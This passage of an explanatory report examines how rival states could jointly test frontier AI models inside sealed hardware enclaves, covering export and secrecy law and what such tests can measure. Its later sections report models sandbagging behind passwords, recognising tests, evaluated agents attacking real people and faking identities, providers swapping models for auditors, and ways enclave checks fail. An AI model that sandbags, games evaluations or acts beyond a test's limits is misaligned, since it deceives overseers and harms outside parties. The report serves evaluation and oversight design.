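A could argue that no export has happened, because the rule refers to giving the key to a person and an enclave is not a person. If the hardware works, nobody in Switzerland can read the weights.

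BIS could argue that the exemption for end-to-end encryption covers only sending, taking and storing a file, not running a model. Deloitte (2017) describes such encryption as protecting data all the way from sender to recipient, with no third-party access in between. When the model runs, however, its weights become readable inside a third party's chip. If the exemption doesn't apply, the original transmission was an export, even if no one read the file.

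The second argument seems stronger because it fits the wording of the exemption, but neither is certain. Latham & Watkins note that BIS didn't intend the exemption to cover every use of cloud computing. TIMEWELL, a Japanese commentary, goes further and says that treating the exemption as a general rule for the cloud misreads it. A could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before sending anything. BIS issued three on cloud computing between 2009 and 2014, but each dealt with particular facts.

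Known attacks on enclaves weaken A's case. If the host used a forged attestation report, as TEE.fail made possible, A might have given a foreign person the key without knowing it.

Exporters must also get the encryption right themselves. Microsoft's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* says that cloud customers are responsible for meeting the conditions. Ryan Heidorn, a compliance specialist, warned in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carveout* (2020) that true end-to-end encryption is "probably more difficult than you'd think".

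Heidorn was discussing a similar exemption in the State Department's rules on military technology. Those rules matter if B is American and its tasks contain technical details of weapons. As quoted by JD Supra, the exemption doesn't cover files sent to or stored in Russia or any country on a State Department list that includes China. Data passing through a country over the internet doesn't count as stored there.

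### Visitors and remote users

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" requires a licence if sending the technology or code to that country would.

This affects the sealed room in A, the arrangement that best protects A's weights. If A is American and B is Chinese, B's guards could stand beside the machine without learning anything controlled. B's engineers would have more trouble reviewing A's code before the run, because reading controlled source code counts as a release. The 2026 double-blind procedure lets A black out parts of its code, which could reduce the legal problem as well as protect trade secrets.

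BIS has treated remote use more leniently. It traditionally held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the user can't download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By that reasoning, a Chinese institute could remotely test a model hosted in the United States without the weights being exported.

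Congress may give BIS the power to require licences for remote use of anything it controls. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, and the bill was in a Senate committee in March.

People disagree about how much power BIS already has. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models remotely on American chips. BIS's November rule covers many of those cases by licensing chips according to how a data centre will use them. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable".

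### Classified and nuclear test material

The BIS and State Department encryption exemptions cover only unclassified material, so neither applies to classified tests. The US government sends classified information over ordinary networks using encryption approved by the National Security Agency (NSA), but the recipient must decrypt it in an approved facility, and a commercial enclave in China would not qualify. Under US disclosure rules, the agency responsible for the information would also have to authorise its release to a foreign government.

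Nuclear tasks are also subject to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" and have long disagreed about whether the government can enforce the rule against private people who work something out for themselves. Energy Department rules also restrict help with civilian nuclear technology, even if the information is unclassified, and such help to China usually needs specific approval.

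### Personal data in the tests

A test set can contain personal data, such as real patients' genomes in a biology task or real employees' names in a phishing task. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in effect since April 2025, restricts deals that give China and five other countries access to such data. The rule covers, for example, genomic data on more than 100 Americans and health or financial data on more than 10,000.

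The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or anonymised, so using an enclave would not avoid the rule. It exempts official US government business, which could cover a test run by an American institute, but a private laboratory in A's position would have less protection. In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot can reproduce sensitive data from its training, and selling access to it can amount to selling the data.

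European law would matter if a European institute supplied the tests or if the shared machine were in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data outside Europe, and European regulators count remote access from abroad as a transfer. American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework can receive such data more easily, but China has no equivalent arrangement.

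The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, published guidance on encrypted transfers in 2021. The board accepts storage abroad if the keys stay in Europe and, under certain conditions, computation split between several parties so that none can read the data alone. It could not identify an adequate technical safeguard for a foreign cloud service that needs readable data, if the government there has excessive powers to demand access. An enclave falls between these cases, because the chip processes readable data but the cloud company isn't supposed to see it.

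In 2025, the EU's top court held that data with names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. A host without the key to the codes could make a similar argument, but the ruling did not concern enclaves. B could avoid the problem by inventing the people in its tasks.

### China's controls on models and data

China moved towards controlling exports of model weights just as the United States dropped its own export control on them. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and its science and technology ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Public comments closed on November 15.

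China's draft export controls would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Models that are already open would be exempt, and developers who open a model later could get a licence automatically.

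The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Its spokesperson told Xinhua, the official news agency, that deploying a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, but giving foreigners access through an API (a connection between programs), an app or a website does not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the same distinction.

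Running a Chinese model in a foreign enclave looks like local deployment, and the spokesperson made no exception for encryption. The draft does offer automatic licences for lower-risk cases, such as a company's own cloud abroad. A Chinese laboratory could argue that an enclave it controls is just as safe, but the ministry would probably be less willing to agree if an American company owned the building.

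Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. Registration can be quick. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

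Chinese tests would fall under the Data Security Law of 2021, which creates a category of "important data" whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Sending such data abroad requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Rules from 2024 narrowed this requirement, so companies need not treat data as important unless a regulator has told them it is or said so publicly.

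CAC's guidance also treats data as leaving China if foreigners can view it from abroad, even if it stays on a Chinese server. China is therefore stricter about remote access to important data than about remote use of a restricted model.

A government institute's 200 secret biology and hacking tasks would more likely count as state secrets. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids sending such secrets abroad without approval, even in encrypted form.

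### The rules applied to A and B

The table applies when the model is closed and unreleased and the machine or recipient is in the other country. It covers both versions of the example, so each item can travel in either direction.

| What crosses the border | United States to China | China to United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, even encrypted | Allowed in many cases. Needs approval for listed recipients and certain military or weapons uses (Export Administration Regulations, part 744) | Registration needed now for listed technologies (Announcement 48). Under the draft list, needs approval above two trillion weights and barred if trained on key sensitive national data |
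| Test prompts | Barred if classified or nuclear-related, unless the government authorises release (Executive Order 13526, Atomic Energy Act). Needs approval if they contain controlled technology (Export Administration Regulations). Otherwise allowed | Barred if state secrets, unless the authorities approve (State Secrets Law). Needs approval if important data (Data Security Law). Otherwise mostly allowed |
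| Model outputs | Unclear. Remote use is usually not an export of the model, but an answer may contain controlled technology (BIS advisory opinions, Export Administration Regulations) | Unclear. API access to restricted models is outside the draft list, but an answer may contain prohibited technology, important data or a secret |
| Aggregate scores | Usually allowed if unclassified. Barred if the score is classified, unless the government authorises release (Executive Order 13526) | Unclear. Depends on whether officials treat the score as important data or a state secret |

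A's model in the earlier examples had a trillion weights, so a Chinese version would fall below the draft's size limit. The draft could still cover it for other reasons, such as its training data.

### Why answers and scores can be restricted too

Suppose an American model is tested on Chinese tasks without its weights leaving the United States. Beijing has approved sending the tasks, one of which is to explain how to produce a dangerous toxin. If the model gives a detailed and correct answer, that answer may be controlled technology, and sending it to China could require a licence.

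It isn't clear who would be responsible. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, BIS treated the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter of data that the customer creates on rented computers. By that reasoning, B would be the exporter. But A supplied both the computer and the model that wrote the answer, so BIS might hold A responsible instead.

BIS's rules normally don't cover an answer that only repeats published information. In a double-blind evaluation, however, A isn't allowed to read the answers, in order to protect B's tasks, so A can't check whether it is breaking export law. Scoring the answers inside the enclave and releasing only a pass or fail for each task would avoid most of this problem.

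Hacking tests raise a similar problem in China. According to the ministry's answers to reporters, the draft list would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The spokesperson's exception for API access referred to restricted models and did not mention prohibited technology. If an American institute asked a Chinese model to write attack code and the model did so, sending that code to the institute might therefore be illegal.

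A score contains far less information, but it can still be sensitive. A rival that learns a model solved 140 of 200 tasks could infer how well the other state can now automate attacks. US classification rules cover capabilities that affect national security, and they allow officials to classify a collection of facts even if each fact is harmless alone. The two governments would have to agree before the run that each could receive the score, because otherwise one of them could classify a result it disliked.

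### Who could approve a joint test

No single agency on either side could approve everything.

| What needs approval | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian technology, including some weights and code | Commerce Department (BIS) | Commerce ministry, with the science ministry |
| Military technology | State Department | Commerce ministry and military export authorities |
| Classified tests or results | The agency that classified them | The body that holds the secret, with the secrecy authorities |
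| Nuclear information | Energy Department, with other agencies | Nuclear and secrecy authorities |
| Personal or important data | Justice Department | CAC |

The US government has begun to organise secret testing of American models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

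Trump's AI executive order provides for classified benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models" with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with other agencies. Summaries differ on who sets up the process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* names the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, while Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) names the White House science office, the standards agency NIST, CISA and others. Both give a 60-day deadline.

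Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the new process to build on the work of CAISI, which already tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements.

This gives an American institute in B's position a set of secret hacking tests, but they would be especially hard to use on a Chinese model. If the machine running the tests were in China, the NSA would have to let classified tasks enter a rival's territory. If it were in the United States, a Chinese laboratory would have to send its weights to the country whose intelligence agency wrote the tests. CAISI could more easily write unclassified tasks for a joint evaluation, as long as they contained no controlled technology.

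China's draft list offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources. The ministry also says China wants to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI. A joint evaluation might qualify as research, although the ministry hasn't said so.

China's regulations on technology trade require an exporter of restricted technology to get preliminary approval before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign partner, and a licence after it signs the contract. If the draft list takes effect, a Chinese laboratory may need Beijing's permission before it can discuss with the Americans how the enclave should work.

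## What a sealed evaluation can measure

Suppose the hardware stays secure, the guards do their job and both governments have approved the run. The enclave returns a score of 20%, because A's model solved 40 of B's 200 tasks. Neither side has learned the other's secrets, but B still has to decide what the score means.

A high score would be fairly easy to interpret. A hasn't seen the tasks, so it couldn't have coached the model on them, and solving 150 hard hacking tasks shows that the model can hack. A low score is harder to interpret, because most of what can go wrong makes the model look less dangerous than it is. The model may be weak, but A may also have sent a weaker version, B may not have found the right prompts, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

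### Which model the score describes

The enclave can show B which file it tested, but not how that file compares with the others on A's servers. Developers make many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which found that one leading laboratory had tested 27 private variants there and published only the top scorer. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, A would want a low score instead. It could run its own hacking tests on its versions and submit the lowest scorer.

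The tested and released versions can also differ without anyone intending it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

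If A served its public model from enclaves, B could check that the public model was the tested file, as in the Attestable Audits design of Schnabl and colleagues. Otherwise B would have to judge from the public model's answers whether it was the same model. Mismatches are common even with open models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

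Several methods try to detect a substitute from its text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks how likely the genuine model would have been to write each answer, which requires a copy of the weights that B doesn't have. The hardest case is a provider that uses the substitute for only a small share of requests. *One Token Is Enough* uses the fact that language models, when asked for a random number, pick some numbers more often than others. The pattern differs between models, which helps to identify them. B could record this pattern during the sealed run and compare it with A's public service later, though a little extra training in hacking might not change the pattern.

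A determined provider can defeat such methods by recognising the auditor's questions and sending only those to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method works reliably against such a provider and that hardware attestation is the most robust option. An enclave is therefore the best available way for B to know which file it is testing, though B remains uncertain about files that A never shows it.

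B could narrow that gap by asking for several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Charnock and colleagues include these among the things an owner can give evaluators. If a late checkpoint did much worse at hacking than an earlier one, B would have a reason to ask why. But A would choose which checkpoints to provide, so B would still need inspections or intelligence to learn what else A had.

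### How hard B can try

Finding the most a model can do usually takes many attempts. Evaluators try a prompt, read the transcript, work out why the model failed and try again. Charnock and colleagues describe the access that helps:

- a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests
- the model's raw reasoning, which can show whether it refused, held back or didn't know the answer
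- the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, which allow more accurate estimates than counting successes
- permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own examples, which gives a more reliable upper limit on its abilities

A sealed run leaves less room for trial and error. In the double-blind procedure, code runs only after both sides have approved it, so A would have to review each change B made to its test program. Time is already short in ordinary evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. If A took one working day to review each change, even 20 business days would allow at most 20 revisions, which an evaluator with ordinary access could make in an afternoon.

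The two sides could avoid most of these reviews by approving a general test program once. B would then put its prompts, worked examples and number of attempts in its encrypted data and could change them without giving A new code to review. In return, A would probably want a limit on the number of runs and on what each run could output.

B could also practise on open models at home before the sealed run, but what works on one model may fail on another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how well models can recognise tests. Questions that brought out this ability very well in one model could do little better than chance with others. Hacking prompts may transfer better, but B couldn't count on it.

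Further training would be harder to arrange. Hurel and colleagues rank it second of their three levels of access, above sending prompts. The Pour Demain enclave that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe doesn't offer it, and neither of OpenMined's double-blind trials included it. An enclave can in principle run a training program like any other, but A would have to let a rival's program change its weights, and the enclave would have to destroy the altered copy afterwards.

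### Models that recognise a test

Secret tasks stop A from training its model to fail those particular tasks, but the model can still detect that it is being tested, because a question can look like a test even if nobody outside B has seen it.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. One of the questions was whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. A model could recognize B's secret tasks as tests in the same way.

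The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they notice one unprompted or act on it. There is separate evidence that some do notice. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an evaluation company, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in certain experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge how well aligned a leading model was because the model mentioned being tested so often.

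That evaluator was studying how the model chose to behave, which can easily change when the model recognizes a test. B's tasks measure ability, so recognizing the test matters only if the model then fails on purpose.

A could also train the model to fail, without relying on the model's own motives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch this. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

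A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still worse than chance.

No hardware check would detect a model that behaves differently when the prompt contains a password. Its hash is the same either way, so B could test exactly the file that A deploys and still get a misleading score.

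The evaluators also found a promising remedy. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the kind of task it was failing restored its full performance, and this worked on every sandbagging model in the experiment. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement alone does not prove sandbagging. This matters less to B, which mainly wants to know what the model can do.

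Training on other kinds of task didn't work, so B would need a correct worked answer from the same subject as its secret tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Both of their sandbagging models came from one Llama model with 70 billion weights. Even so, given their result, permission to train the model further is the most useful access B could ask for.

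Evaluators could also alter the model's internal signals, which Pour Demain's design already allows. Li and colleagues cite studies in which suppressing or strengthening the signals linked to test awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests. But A would have prepared this model and might have prepared it for inspection too. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, tools that read the internal signals worked better than reading transcripts, yet the honest models' odd habits set off false alarms.

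### Who reads the answers

A program inside the enclave can mark some tasks by itself. A hacking task often ends when the agent finds a protected piece of data, and the program only has to check that it found the right one. Many biology tasks call for a long plan, in which one wrong step may ruin the plan and several others may not matter. An expert has to read such a plan to judge it.

In the general design by Trask and colleagues, the evaluator receives only overall figures, but in the 2026 trial AVERI's staff read and judged the answers.

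A would find this much harder to accept than Google did, because B would receive up to 200 detailed answers from an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Some might contain working attack code or solve a problem that B's own experts could not, which would give B the kind of help the evaluation was supposed to measure.

B could load a second language model into the enclave to mark the answers. But the model judges in the international exercise of July 2025 were often too lenient, and a lenient judge can distort the score badly when most answers are wrong. Suppose A's model solved 40 of the 200 tasks, and the judge wrongly passed one in five of the other 160 answers. Those 32 extra passes would raise the score from 20% to 36%. This time the error would make the model look more dangerous, so A would have reason to object.

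The two sides could compromise by releasing a random 20 of the 200 answers for experts to mark. This would show whether the judge was badly wrong, but not exactly how wrong. They could also let experts read all 200 answers in a sealed room and send out only their verdicts, as researchers have proposed for a neutral data centre.

### How much a result reveals

Before the run, A and B must agree on what may leave the enclave. A result with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. With 200 tasks there are 201 possible pass counts, from 0 to 200, so a single count carries at most log₂ 201 ≈ 7.65 bits.

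If each full answer has 1,000 tokens and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, each token carries up to 17 bits, and 200 answers carry up to 3.4 million bits.

| What B receives | Most it can carry | What B can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the score passed an agreed threshold | 1 bit | Whether to worry |
| One pass count | 7.65 bits | The overall success rate |
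| Separate counts for 100 hacking and 100 biology tasks | 13.3 bits | Which subject the model is good at |
| Pass or fail for each task | 200 bits | Which tasks it can do |
| Full answers | About 3.4 million bits | How it succeeded and often why it failed |

Reporting separate counts for hacking and biology tasks would add fewer than six bits to the result, and B could then distinguish between models with the same overall score. A model that solved 40 hacking tasks and no biology tasks would score 20%, as would one that solved 20 of each, but B would respond to them very differently.

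These limits assume one attempt at each task. If B made ten attempts at each and received every result, the limit would rise from 200 bits to 2,000, so more thorough testing also leaks more information.

Even full answers contain far less data than the weights. At 3.4 million bits per run, B would need more than two million runs to extract a terabyte. But some bits are far more valuable than others. An encryption key is often only 256 bits long, so code supplied by B must not be able to reach the part of the enclave that holds the keys. A short piece of working attack code might also be worth more to B than the score.

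### How precise the score is

Chance also affects the result, because B's 200 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks it could have written. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 200, the margin is about ±5.5 percentage points, so the model's success rate on tasks of this kind is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 tasks. Repeating the same 200 would average out the random variation in the model's answers but not in B's choice of tasks.

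Comparing two models is harder still. If A's next model were tested on 200 new tasks, its score would have to rise by about eight points before B could be confident that it had improved. Reusing the old tasks and getting a result for each would make the comparison more precise, because B could see which ones had changed from fail to pass.

The formula accounts only for random error. Differences in prompting alone produced a gap of more than nine points in the international network's first exercise. Weak elicitation or sandbagging could therefore easily distort B's result by more than 5.5 points, and adding more tasks wouldn't correct the distortion.

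### Tests of agents

Hacking agents work through many steps, often on a simulated network. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that AISI also gave its agents access to the open internet so they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking, too, to see the most the models could do.

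AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. METR (2026) found that OpenAI agents had left a supposedly isolated evaluation and attacked another company.

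A joint evaluation would have to keep its agents off the internet to protect B's tasks and prevent such incidents. B would then have to supply every tool an agent might need, and the agent might do worse than it would outside the sealed environment. A run lasting several days would also give a hostile host that long to attack the machine.

Secrecy also makes misconduct harder to notice. AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic leaving its systems, and staff then read what the agents had done. In a sealed evaluation, A can't read the agent's commands because they would reveal B's tasks, and B may have agreed to receive only a score. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. A monitor like this for A and B would have to run inside the enclave, and both would have to approve it beforehand.

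Mistakes in the test would be easy to miss for the same reason. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to treat the task as impossible without breaking its limits. If B received only a list of passes and fails, it might mistake such an error for a weakness in the model.

### Would an enclave stop a model that tampers?

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt a model that tampered with its weights or test program. The enclave would have to keep checking both while the model ran, which ordinary attestation doesn't do. Even constant checking would have missed what AISI saw, because those agents misused internet access they already had. They didn't break out of their sandbox, and AISI doesn't report that they changed their own weights. A hacking agent also writes and runs new programs as part of its work, so an enclave that halted at every change would stop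 every test of such an agent. The check could sensibly cover only the weights and the test program. This would help against a model that tried to edit its own score, but an agent can do a great deal of harm without changing either.

Limiting what the agent can reach seems more useful. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that puts each party's code in a separate compartment inside the enclave. The parties agree in advance which compartments may exchange data. The attestation report covers that agreement, and nobody can change it while the machine is running. The slowdown ranged from almost none to about twofold, depending on how a program used memory.

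In a test of agents, such compartments could keep the model away from the marking program and B's answer key. This would work only if the compartments had no flaws the model could exploit, and B is running the test because it suspects that the model is good at finding flaws.
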